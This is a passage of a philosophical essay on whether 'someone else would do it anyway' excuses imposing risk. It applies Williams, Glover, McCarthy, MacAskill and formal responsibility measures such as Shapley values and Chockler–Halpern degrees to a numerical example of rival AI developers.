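Each of Parfit's two shooters fires whatever the other does, but in a replacement case the second person acts only if the first refuses. The best-known example comes from *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams 1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the view that an act is right or wrong according to its effects on everyone's welfare, and Bernard Williams criticises it.

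Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory won't go away if George refuses. The job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples about it and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older man wants George to have the job partly because that zeal alarms him.

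George would do some good by accepting, as measured by the counterfactual difference, because the research would go more slowly than under the keener chemist. Developer A's −3 points arise similarly, because A sometimes takes first place from a more dangerous rival. But the laboratory has one vacancy, so George would replace the keener chemist completely, while A only competes with B. The cases would be more alike if a government licensed a single developer and B got the licence if A declined it.

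| Percentage points | Two developers racing | One licence, B more dangerous | One licence, B as safe as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk without A | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Total risk with A | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Counterfactual difference for A | −3 | −12 | 0 |
| Proximate-cause probability for A | 5 | 8 | 8 |

A does the most good in the middle column, which is George's case. But A's proximate-cause probability is higher there than in the race, because its system is the only one that can fail. A limit on what each developer itself causes could therefore allow A to enter the race but forbid it to take the licence, even though taking the licence would make everyone much safer. The last column is the arms seller's case, in which competitors would supply the same weapons.

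### Williams on responsibility

Williams thinks a utilitarian must tell George to take the job, and must find the answer obvious. Many people think that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does", and less so for what others do. Williams is most troubled that utilitarians can't give this idea any basic weight. On their view, George is just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he brings about, a doctrine Williams calls negative responsibility.

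In a second example, Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he finds soldiers in a small town about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. The captain offers him, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one villager himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, and if he declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept.

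If Jim declines, the relatives can truthfully tell him that he could have prevented the deaths. Williams agrees, but denies that Jim would have made them happen. Pedro has intentions of his own, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". Similarly, a careful developer that stays out of the field may fail to prevent a rival's catastrophe, but it doesn't make the rival build anything.

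None of this implies that Jim should refuse. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2014) quotes a later passage in which Williams says the utilitarian is "probably right" about Jim. Other considerations can therefore outweigh special responsibility, and can do so more easily in Jim's case, where accepting saves nineteen lives, than in George's, where accepting only slows some research. The stakes for Developer A are closer to Jim's. If an AI catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, three percentage points of risk amount to an expected 240 million deaths.

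Critics often call a refusal squeamish because they think it spares the agent's feelings at other people's expense. Williams replies that these critics have already assumed a utilitarian view of those feelings. If Jim's revulsion were just an unpleasant experience, it would count for almost nothing against nineteen lives. But Jim feels it because he thinks killing the villager would be wrong, and the unpleasantness of the feeling doesn't show that he is mistaken. Williams also argues that a utilitarian can't justify George's refusal by counting the guilt he would feel in the job. If taking the job is otherwise best, the guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards, so a consistent utilitarian should give it little or no weight.

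### Glover on excuses that sound alike

Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover 2003) opens with a scientist much like George and with British arms sales to apartheid South Africa. Defenders of both say that someone else would do the same thing if they didn't, and this may be true. But someone will also always take the job of hired killer, gas-chamber overseer or police torturer. Few people would take the excuse seriously from a torturer, yet Glover thinks it is very hard to refute if we judge acts by their consequences.

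Other excuses sound similar but need different answers. People sometimes don't give to charity because world poverty is so vast that their money would barely reduce it. Glover treats this as an illusion of scale, because saving one life matters just as much when millions of others remain in danger.

Some effects are tiny, though. Running a heater during an electricity shortage might lengthen everybody's power cut by a hundredth of a second. Glover answers this version of the excuse with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, each stealing one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. Each bowl holds a hundred beans and nobody can notice the loss of one, so each bandit leaves believing he has harmed no one. The villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover concludes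 that each bandit has caused a hundredth of the harm to each villager, and calls this the principle of divisibility.

The principle applies only where harm is a matter of degree. It doesn't apply to an election, which has a sharp threshold, so a vote that neither makes nor breaks a tie doesn't affect who wins. The principle also doesn't refute the replacement excuse, because the bandits' thefts add up, whereas one arms seller's delivery replaces another's.

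Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. Glover follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of an act has to include its circumstances. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone took a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and the answer is the same as for one scientist. Following a version of the test that leaves out other people's behaviour can be disastrous. For example, a state might disarm because universal disarmament would be good, and then be destroyed by a rival that kept its weapons.

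Glover finds it more promising to answer the excuse by looking at side effects. A scientist who refuses the job might do useful research that the other applicants would never have chosen. Refusing on principle might also influence colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job while secretly planning to work slowly requires years of deception, which could spread into the rest of the scientist's life. Glover also warns of "spirals", in which each person's conduct affects how others behave, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

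In the running example, B's haste is a side effect of this kind. If A's directors left it out, they would calculate a difference of −5 points instead of −3.

Glover admits that side effects don't always count against taking the job. A scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospects might do more good by accepting it. Such a scientist could still refuse on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that the agent can keep clean hands, and that we easily confuse admiring a person with approving of what the person does. If Jim said he simply couldn't shoot, Glover would see a fine trait that was too strong in him. He would find it far less admirable if Jim said he had read Williams and must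 preserve his integrity even though nineteen more people would die.

The complaint about clean hands applies only when refusing makes things worse. It applies to Jim, and to Developer A if staying out would raise total risk from 17% to 20%. It doesn't apply to an arms seller whose rivals would deliver exactly the same weapons, because refusing would leave the victims no worse off and the seller would lose only a profit.

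### The killer who was waiting

Someone who accepts a constraint can say that the replacement excuse is irrelevant to whether the constraint was broken. A murderer is still a murderer if another assassin was waiting round the corner, because the second assassin's plans don't change what the first one did or what came of it. In the same way, a developer can't satisfy "do not impose a risk of catastrophe" by showing that a rival would have imposed one instead.

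This argument is convincing for killing, but whether it works for risk depends on how the constraint is worded. A complies with the probability wording because total risk falls. Smith's causal wording counts only deaths that result from A's own act, and under that wording A still imposes a 5% risk.

The case of the waiting killer gives a reason to prefer the causal wording. Suppose Y will certainly kill the victim today if X does not. The probability that the victim dies today is then 100% whether or not X shoots, so on the probability wording, X imposes no risk of death today by firing at the victim's head.

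A defender of the probability wording might accept a separate rule against actual killing and keep the probability test for mere risks. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, offers a reason not to split the rules. On McCarthy's view, the right not to be harmed by others is not distinct from the right against risk, because knowingly harming someone is just imposing a risk with a probability of one. If so, the same wording has to work for certain harm as well as for a 5% risk.

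Governments still use the excuse to justify selling weapons. In 2014, police in Hong Kong fired British-made tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. The British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, dismissed its origin as immaterial, saying, "They could buy CS gas from the US." Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*. An American official could have said the same about Britain, and both officials would have been right about the other country while accepting no responsibility for the gas.

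Many philosophers who accept constraints on harming still give some weight to whether someone else would have done the harm anyway. Christensen observes that they would allow Jim to shoot one of the twenty villagers to save the rest, but not someone from a neighbouring village whom the soldiers had no intention of killing. It seems to matter that the first victim would have died anyway, but that alone is not enough to justify the killing. In Victor Tadros's variation, the soldier plans to kill only one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans for doing it instead. Jim's act would leave the villager no worse off, yet Tadros thinks it is surely wrong.

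Unlike Jim, who has to kill to earn the jellybeans, an arms exporter gets its money even if rebels destroy the weapons on delivery. A constraint that covers only intended harm would therefore not apply to the exporter, or to most AI risk. Christensen sketches another objection, that the exporter exploits the victims by treating their vulnerability as a chance for gain. A funeral director also earns money from misfortune, but by relieving it. On this view, a developer resembles the funeral director if it makes people safer, and the arms exporter if it is just as dangerous as its rival.

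### Who can complain?

A's entry reduces each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 20% to 17%, so none of them seems to have grounds to object. If a constraint exists to protect the people at risk, it's hard to see whom it protects by keeping A out.

MacAskill uses this reply in a discussion of careers. Sophie, a graduate who wants to do good, could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. The company's emissions harm people, but if she declines the job, another engineer will take it and probably care less about emissions. If Sophie takes the job, nobody is worse off, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill compares her to Jim and argues that the world's poorest people, if well informed, would all ask her to accept.

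MacAskill only ranks careers by how much altruistic reason there is to choose them, and sets aside what a person is obliged to do. He also excludes "reprehensible" careers such as hit man or concentration camp guard. He gives practical reasons for excluding them, such as the damage they would do to philanthropy's reputation, but says the moral reasons are stronger.

The complaint-based reply doesn't explain why those reasons are stronger. Suppose a hit man donates his fee to charity, and another hit man would have taken the same contract and kept the money. The victim is no worse off and the charity's beneficiaries are better off, just as in Sophie's case. So either the hit man doesn't wrong the victim or, much more plausibly, people can have a complaint against someone who leaves them no worse off.

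The victim has no complaint in the sense of a reason to wish that this hit man had refused the job, but does have one in the sense of a claim against whoever does the killing. The same distinction applies to risk. Suppose Y is about to play Russian roulette on a sleeping person, with a 20% chance of killing them, and X gets there first with a gun that has a 5% chance of firing. If this was the only way to stop Y, the sleeper might thank X. If X did it for fun and knew nothing of Y, the sleeper has good reason to feel wronged, even though X reduced the danger by the same amount.

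Replacement can also change who suffers. MacAskill gives the example of a financial trader whose speculation makes wheat prices more volatile and so hurts the global poor. A different trader would have made different trades and hurt different people, so some people are worse off because this trader took the job. MacAskill therefore defends such a career instead on the grounds that the trader foresees the harm without intending it and may prevent greater harm elsewhere.

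A catastrophe that didn't kill everyone could raise the same problem. Suppose A's entry cut the risk from 20% to 10% for half the world's population and raised it from 20% to 24% for the other half. The average risk would fall to 17%, but the second half would have a simple complaint that A had raised their risk by 4 percentage points.

Even if everyone's risk falls, some people may die who would otherwise have lived. Imagine that Pedro is going to shoot twenty of a hundred villagers, chosen by lot. If Jim takes part, they will draw new lots, and Jim will shoot five people and Pedro twelve. Each villager's chance of death falls from 20% to 17%, so all hundred might beg Jim to join in. But on average, four of the five people he shoots would have survived the original draw. The figures match the running example, in which A's system causes a catastrophe in 5 runs out of 100, and in 4 of those,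 B alone would not have caused one.

Philosophers call a judgement ex ante if it relies on the prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and ex post if it relies on the outcome. No villager is worse off ex ante because of Jim, but about four of his victims are worse off ex post. The complaint-based reply therefore depends on the ex ante view, and it is most convincing when everybody faces the same risk and nobody yet knows who will be unlucky.

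### McCarthy's right against risk

McCarthy takes the ex ante view of whether an act is permissible, but still holds that everyone has a right that other people not impose risks on them, even tiny ones. This right doesn't forbid everyday life, because McCarthy thinks infringing a right is sometimes permissible. Suppose someone needs a small amount of a drug to stay alive, and the only supply belongs to a neighbour who is away on holiday. The person may take the drug, but the neighbour still has a right to it, so the person must compensate the neighbour.

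Roughly, McCarthy thinks it is permissible to infringe a right if the good this does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. The burden of a risk is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm and a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm are both burdens of one unit. A small benefit can justify imposing a small risk, but a high dose of radiation is so dangerous that normally no benefit would justify imposing it without consent.

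McCarthy doesn't discuss rivals, but we can apply the method to Developer A. Let a death count as 100 units. A's own system imposes a burden of 5% × 100 = 5 units on each person. A's presence also reduces the risk from B's system from 20% to 12%, which benefits the same person by 8 units. McCarthy suggests that the benefit probably has to be much greater than the burden, and here it is only 1.6 times as large. A lower ratio might be enough in this case, though, because the same people bear the burden and receive the benefit. With a single licence, the benefit would be 20 units and the burden 8, a ratio of 2.5.

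Alternatively, we could subtract first and say that A leaves everyone 3 units better off, so there is no infringement to justify. McCarthy's text gives some support to each reading. He calculates a burden from the probability of the harm, which suggests a burden of 5, but he also describes the burden as "prospectively worse off", which suggests a comparison with the world without A.

Compensation gives a reason not to start by subtracting the harm B might have done. For most risks, McCarthy favours what he calls the Natural Lottery Rule, under which anyone who imposes a risk must compensate the people who are harmed as a result, and owes nothing to the rest. If A's system injured someone, it would be odd for A to owe nothing because B might have injured more people. But that result is hard to avoid if A's entry never infringed anyone's right. The underlying point, made in a project description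 from Stockholm University, is that an act may be permissible even when someone has a right against it.

The argument from the waiting killer and the complaint-based reply can therefore both be partly right. A must answer for the risk it imposes, whatever B would have done, as the waiting-killer argument shows, but the complaint-based reply offers a justification for imposing it. A developer that accepted both would treat its 5% as a risk it had to justify and keep reducing, and would not take −3 as proof that it had imposed no risk.

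This theory is harder to apply to an AI catastrophe than to ordinary accidents. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, payment comes after the harm, which is worthless if nobody survives to receive it. McCarthy's alternative is to pay people directly for bearing the risk, but he notes how hard it is to identify everyone at risk and to estimate the probabilities. He also thinks that we ought to ask for consent before infringing a right unless asking would be unduly onerous, as it often is when a risk affects very many people. That exception is uncomfortable here because it excuses a developer from asking for consent on the grounds that the developer endangers so many people.

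McCarthy thinks that a constraint can be stronger when more people are put at risk. He thinks that if it is wrong to dump a chemical in a pond and give one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, it is also wrong to pour it into a river and give a million people a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each. If more people were involved in Developer A's case, A would impose more burdens but also protect more people from B, so the ratio of 8 to 5 would stay the same.

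Smith looks for the solution in the concept of risk, not in the theory of rights. Smith distinguishes risk as probability from a second notion of risk based on what is normal. If the second notion is what matters morally, none of the three measures captures it, because all three are built from probabilities.

### Whether the replacement is real

So far we have assumed that someone else would step in. MacAskill's main example of replacement is a job that does good. If Sophie became a charity worker and saved ten lives a week, but the next-best applicant would have saved nine, her taking the job would save only one extra life a week.

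Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this kind of comparison the Simple Analysis and argues that it stops too early, because one replacement leads to others. The applicant whom Sophie displaces takes a different job, displaces someone there, and so on. If George takes the job, the keener chemist may likewise join another weapons laboratory and displace a milder candidate there, in which case George's sacrifice achieves nothing. In the same way, B would still have its staff and computers after losing one race and could use them in the next.

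The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Todd helped to found, later retreated from the argument. *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) advises that nobody should be confident that being replaceable gives them little impact without a much more detailed analysis. It adds that people who are well suited to a job are probably not especially replaceable, which strengthens the case for taking useful jobs and against taking harmful ones. A developer with unusually talented staff therefore can't easily claim that an equally capable company would have appeared in its place.

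Christensen asks what a seller knew at the time of the sale. In one of his cases, an exporter sells weapons to an oppressive regime when the evidence suggests that nobody else is offering them, and later discovers that other suppliers were. In another, the sale makes no difference and the evidence shows this, but the official who approves it never looks at the evidence. Christensen faults both decisions, because the claim that a weapons sale makes no difference is surprising and people should check it before relying on it. He also notes that extra sellers can drive down prices, letting a regime buy more. Whether a market replaces a supplier that withdraws is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between industries.

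MacAskill grants, for the sake of argument, that George has a strong reason of integrity to refuse, but denies that this reason applies to everyone. Some people have no deep commitment against the work, and others have a mistaken one, as when a climate campaigner refuses a petrochemical salary that could pay for a larger cut in emissions. MacAskill's example is Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to fund Karl Marx.

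MacAskill also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. A developer would find his example hard to follow, because Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, whereas a developer that wants to displace a dangerous rival has to keep up with it. In the running example, competition raises A's failure rate from 8% to 10%. MacAskill warns that people in lucrative careers may absorb their colleagues' values, though he thinks they can reduce this danger by publicly announcing their intentions or legally binding themselves to give.

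Economists have run experiments on how people respond to such excuses. Examples include *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) and Bartling and Özdemir's work on the replacement excuse. These experiments show how people behave, but they don't establish what is permissible.

However, companies' behaviour affects whether the excuse is true. Suppose two equally dangerous companies would each stay out of a field if it trusted the other to stay out, but each enters because it expects the other to enter. Both can then truthfully say that someone else would have built the system, but only because both acted on that expectation.

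## An eleven-to-nil vote and formal measures of responsibility

If two equally dangerous developers would each replace the other, each makes a difference of zero. The same is true of two shooters whose bullets would each have killed on their own. Several theorists have looked for a better number than zero. *Responsibility and Blame*, a 2004 paper by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, starts with an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote changed the result, yet all eleven voters helped to bring it about. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six could have changed the result alone, and it seems natural to hold them more responsible.

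### Counting the changes

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on what that party did. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining votes became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. Anyone who did not help to cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

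Parfit's two shooters each have a degree of 1/2, because each shot becomes decisive if we suppose the other was not fired. The voters' degrees add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 election, so a court could not use them directly as shares of a bill. But they fit Parfit's view that there is no fixed quantity of blame to divide.

Counting changes ignores the size of each contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses voters who control blocks of votes. Someone with a single vote can have a degree of 1/2 alongside someone with 1,000, because the single vote would be decisive if the larger block split evenly. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting each party's contribution. In their example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses. They set the porch's limit at 999 pounds and give each person a degree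 of 1/2. This is a slip, because removing either load would save that porch, which makes both degrees 1, with or without weights. The example works if either load alone would break the porch. The degrees are then 1/2 each without weights, and 0.9 and 0.1 with them.

### Blame before the outcome is known

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's "degree of blame" as its expected degree of responsibility over the situations it considers possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one of them has live bullets, but nobody knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility for the death is 1 and the others' is 0, but each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10.

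Because this calculation doesn't require knowing how things turned out, we can apply it to a catastrophe that may never happen. Consider again the developers whose systems run side by side. If they share a flaw, 10 runs in 100 end in a catastrophe for which each developer has a degree of 1/2:

blame for each = 10% × 1/2 = 5%.

If the flaws are independent, A's system alone is flawed in 9 runs and both are flawed in 1:

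blame for each = (9% × 1) + (1% × 1/2) = 9.5%.

Both results match the equal share. But if the systems are dangerous only together, each developer could have prevented all 10 catastrophes by staying out, so each developer's blame is 10%, twice the equal share. If ten developers have the same flaw, each one's blame falls to 1%, as the equal share does.

In one out of 100 runs of the race between A and B, A's system causes a catastrophe that B's would otherwise have caused. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never touched the bottle and imagine that Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle survives, so Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 and Billy's is 0. Some people may reject this scenario because Billy never misses. We would then have to imagine that Billy didn't throw either, which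 is one additional change, so Suzy's degree would be 1/2.

A's entry is necessary for six catastrophes in 100 runs, four from A's own system and two from B's haste. If A's entry plays no part in the catastrophes that B would have caused anyway, adding the pre-empted run brings A's blame to 7%, or 6.5% if we reject the comparison in which Billy misses. Both figures are higher than A's proximate-cause probability of 5% because they include the harm A does by making B hurry. Neither figure is reduced for the nine catastrophes that A's entry prevents.

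The result depends on whose beliefs we use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame for the patient's death is zero relative to what the doctor believed, but high relative to what the doctor should have known and checked. If A's directors wrongly thought their system would fail in only 1% of the cases where it came first, they would put the danger from that system at 0.5% instead of 5%. A regulator that accepted their beliefs would reward A for not testing its system.

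### Averaging over every order of entry

A vote for the winner has a degree of responsibility of 1 in both a 1–0 election and a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern admit that a voter in the second election might reasonably feel less responsible, and mention the Shapley value as a way to distinguish the two cases. It would give all the credit for the result to the only voter in the first election, and a hundredth to each of the winner's voters in the second.

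To calculate Developer A's Shapley value, we imagine the developers entering one at a time and average what A adds to total risk across all possible orders. If A enters first, it raises the risk from zero to 8%, and B then raises it to 17%. If B enters first, it raises the risk to 20%, and A then lowers it to 17%.

| Percentage points added | By A | By B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A enters first | 8 | 9 | 17 |
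| B enters first | −3 | 20 | 17 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 14.5 | 17 |

In symbols,

value for A = ½ × (8 − 3) = 2.5 percentage points,

value for B = ½ × (20 + 9) = 14.5 percentage points.

With n developers, the value for developer i is the sum, over every group S that does not include i, of

[s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where s is the number of developers in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order.

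With two developers, A's Shapley value is the average of the risk A would create alone and the difference A makes to the risk when B is present. The case in which A comes first gets half the weight, even if B actually started years earlier.

The Shapley value is the only measure that meets all four conditions listed in *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), an essay that recommends the method for measuring the impact of charities. When we use the value to assign risk, each condition adds a moral assumption.

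Efficiency requires the values to add up to the total. This assumes that responsibility is fixed in amount and belongs entirely to the listed parties. Symmetry gives equal values to parties that would add the same amount to every group. It leaves out what they knew or intended, so a developer that reluctantly joined a race in response to a rival gets the same value as the rival that started it, if the two are equally dangerous.

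Under the null-player condition, a party that adds nothing to any group has a value of zero. A company that tried to build a dangerous system but had no chance of succeeding would therefore have a value of zero, however bad its intentions. Additivity means that if we split a risk into parts, such as engineered diseases and cyberattacks, a party's value for the whole is the sum of its values for the parts. A developer could then offset the danger it adds in one area by reducing danger in another. Someone who accepts a constraint would object that preventing one harm does not make up for causing a different one.

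Sempere calls the additivity condition "order indifference" and explains it as not caring who comes first, which is a different property that the Shapley value also has. The null-player condition can't be derived from the other three, although Sempere writes that it can. Equal division meets those three and still gives a share to a party that adds nothing. The null-player condition is therefore why the Shapley value gives A 2.5 points, where equal division would give it 8.5.

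### Who counts as a player

The Shapley value depends on the list of parties, and the method doesn't determine who belongs on it. In an example invented by Sempere, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people and a small charity sends reminders that bring in another 500,000. With two players, the charity's value is 250,000 vaccinations. If we treat the government as ten separate agencies, all of them indispensable, the charity's value falls to about 45,000, although everyone has done the same work.

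We can make similar changes to the race between A and B. Suppose a chip maker supplies both developers and neither can build without it. There are now six possible orders, and no risk arises until the chip maker and at least one developer have joined. The third player could instead be an investor whom A, but not B, needs in order to build. Or it could be another developer, C, as dangerous as B. If all three developers are equally likely to come first and fail as often as in a two-way race, total risk is (10% + 24% + 24%) ÷ 3, or about 19.3%.

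| Shapley value, percentage points (rounded) | A | B | Third player | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 2.5 | 14.5 | – | 17 |
| With a chip maker | 0.3 | 6.3 | 10.3 | 17 |
| With A's investor | 0.3 | 16.3 | 0.3 | 17 |
| With Developer C | 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 19.3 |

Adding either the chip maker or the investor changes only our description of the race, but it lowers A's value by more than 2 points. The chip maker is assigned most of the risk because nobody can do any harm without it. Adding the investor raises B's value by almost 2 points, although the investor has nothing to do with B.

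The investor also reveals a loophole. A and its investor together have a value of about 0.7 points, compared with 2.5 when we treat them as one party. If A divided itself into m subsidiaries that were all indispensable, their combined value would be

(8 − 3m)/(m + 1).

With three subsidiaries, this is −0.25, and with ten it is −2. As the number of subsidiaries grows, the result gets closer to −3, A's counterfactual difference. A regulator using Shapley values would therefore need a rule for who counts as one party, which the Shapley value itself cannot provide.

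### Sharing credit and making choices

Sempere's case for the Shapley value begins with cases where counterfactual differences fail. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time. Neither made a difference, since the other would have invented it anyway, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Sempere also imagines ten people who each replicate GPT-2, an early language model, and release it freely. The first release does all the damage, which Sempere puts at 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual difference is zero, but the Shapley value assigns each of them a million units.

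Sempere also argues that people will achieve more if they try to maximise their Shapley values. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. The joint project would fail if either of them withdrew, so each makes a difference of 15 by funding it. They might therefore choose it if each tries to make the biggest difference, and produce 15 units instead of 20. If they maximised their Shapley values, they would choose the separate projects, because each would be credited with 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one.

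Readers objected that this advice can mislead a person who is choosing alone. Suppose Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project. Alice can now produce 15 units by joining him or 10 by working alone, but if she compares her 7.5-unit share of the joint project with 10, she will work alone. The share-of-the-total view misleads Parfit's rescuers in the same way.

A's directors face Alice's problem if B is certain to build. A's Shapley value is positive, at 2.5 points, so a rule against adding risk as measured by Shapley value would keep A out and raise total risk. One remedy is to treat anyone who has already committed as part of the background. A is then the only player, and its Shapley value equals its counterfactual difference of −3 points. If the two companies can decide together, we might treat them as a single player with a value of 17 points. Choosing the players therefore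 settles much the same question as choosing a baseline.

The forum post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. Even if that is right, it doesn't cover two companies in a race, because they are not cooperating.

The Shapley value gives especially odd results when one party replaces another completely. In the case of the single licence, where total risk is 8% if A takes it and 20% if it goes to B, the Shapley values are

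A: ½ × (8 + 8 − 20) = −2 percentage points,

B: ½ × (20 + 8 − 8) = 10 percentage points.

B builds nothing, yet its value is larger than the entire risk. Sempere accepts a milder version of this result for good deeds. In one example, a charity pays $1 million for bed nets, and a government department would have paid $500,000 if the charity hadn't. The department spends nothing on nets and still gets $250,000 of the credit. A constraint against imposing risk applies to what a developer does, and only A's system can fail here. Even if B's willingness to build is dangerous in itself, it doesn't justify giving B 10 points under that constraint.

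### Rival ways to measure a contribution

In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call something a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Under this test, known as the NESS test, both of Parfit's shooters are causes, because either shot alone is sufficient and is therefore a necessary element of the set that contains only that shot. Braham and van Hees then turn the test into a measure of contribution by adapting the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to compare the power of voters.

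Suppose a catastrophe requires the chip maker and at least one of two equally dangerous developers, and all three took part. Three groups were sufficient to cause it: the chip maker with one developer, the chip maker with the other, and all three together. Each developer is necessary to one of these groups, and the chip maker is necessary to all three. The index therefore assigns the chip maker three times as much responsibility as each developer.

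| Measure | Each developer | Chip maker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Penrose–Banzhaf index | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1 |

All three measures rank the chip maker highest, but they give different figures for its contribution, and no further fact about the catastrophe would show which figure is right. Some philosophers conclude that there is no such quantity to measure. Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees* argues that the existence of several equally plausible but conflicting criteria undermines the idea that causation comes in degrees. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) argues that we can explain talk of greater and smaller contributions through other things that do come in degrees, and that no single quantity could play every role people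 want degrees of causation to play. If these philosophers are right, a regulator should choose a measure that suits its purpose, such as dividing costs or encouraging caution, and not claim to have discovered how much each company caused.

In *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, Heitzig and Hiller (2020) choose measures meant to stop people from dodging responsibility for problems such as climate change by pointing to what others will probably do. In their framework, a forecast of other people's free choices is no excuse. A person who votes for an extremist candidate is no less responsible if a poll predicts a landslide for that candidate. Under two of their four measures, each person who votes for the worse of two options is fully responsible, because each took the risk of casting the deciding vote. In an 11–0 vote for the worse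 option, each voter would therefore score 1, not 1/6.

All four measures are in units of probability, so we can apply them to Developer A. Suppose A must decide without knowing whether B will enter. If B stays out, total risk is 8% with A and zero without it. If B enters, total risk is 17% with A and 20% without it.

| Responsibility in percentage points | If A enters | If A stays out |
|---|---|---|
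| Increase in the lowest possible risk | 8 | 0 |
| Increase in the worst-case risk | 0 | 3 |
| Largest possible shortfall | 8 | 3 |
| Negligence | 5 | 0 |

Entering is worse on the first measure, because it guarantees a risk of at least 8%. Staying out is worse on the second, because the risk could then reach 20% instead of 17%. The third measure is the shortfall, or how much worse A's choice could turn out than the alternative. Entering could be 8 points worse, if B stays out, and staying out could be 3 points worse, if B enters, so A bears some responsibility whatever it does. To avoid that result, Heitzig and Hiller define negligence as the shortfall of A's choice minus the smallest shortfall A could have chosen, which gives 8 − 3 = 5 points for entering and zero for staying out. The 5 points match A's proximate-cause probability only by coincidence.

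Heitzig and Hiller conclude that none of their measures is clearly the best. But all four give the same result if B has already entered and can't withdraw. Only one scenario then remains, and A's responsibility is zero for entering and 3 points for staying out. In this framework, "someone else will do it" is a good excuse only once the other party's choice is an established fact rather than a prediction. Most real developers are between these two cases, since a rival that has begun to build can still slow down or stop.

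A rule that excludes all forecasts is severe. If B is 99% likely to enter, A's expected difference is (0.99 × −3) + (0.01 × 8) = −2.89 points, and most people would think that the 99% matters. But A has an interest in overstating that probability, so a regulator might prefer a rule that leaves it out.

### Harm when a backup was waiting

The measures so far deal with responsibility for an outcome. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) ask when an act harms someone, partly because proposed European rules for AI use the word "harm" repeatedly. On their definition, an act harms a person if the outcome leaves that person below a default level of well-being, and if doing that act instead of some alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one.

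Beckers and colleagues' test for causation allows some facts to be held fixed, as in the case of Suzy and Billy. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died anyway, so a simple comparison implies that the heart attack did him no harm. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack harmed him. They reach the same verdict about a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before rebels would have killed everyone in it.

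This supports the view that A's system does harm in the run where it causes a catastrophe that B's would otherwise have caused. The definition can also handle the case of a developer that prevents something worse. In another example, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, and its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car swerves into a safety fence, injuring Bob much less than the collision would have. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because an act is a strict harm only if the alternative would have left the person at least as well off. The manufacturer can admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

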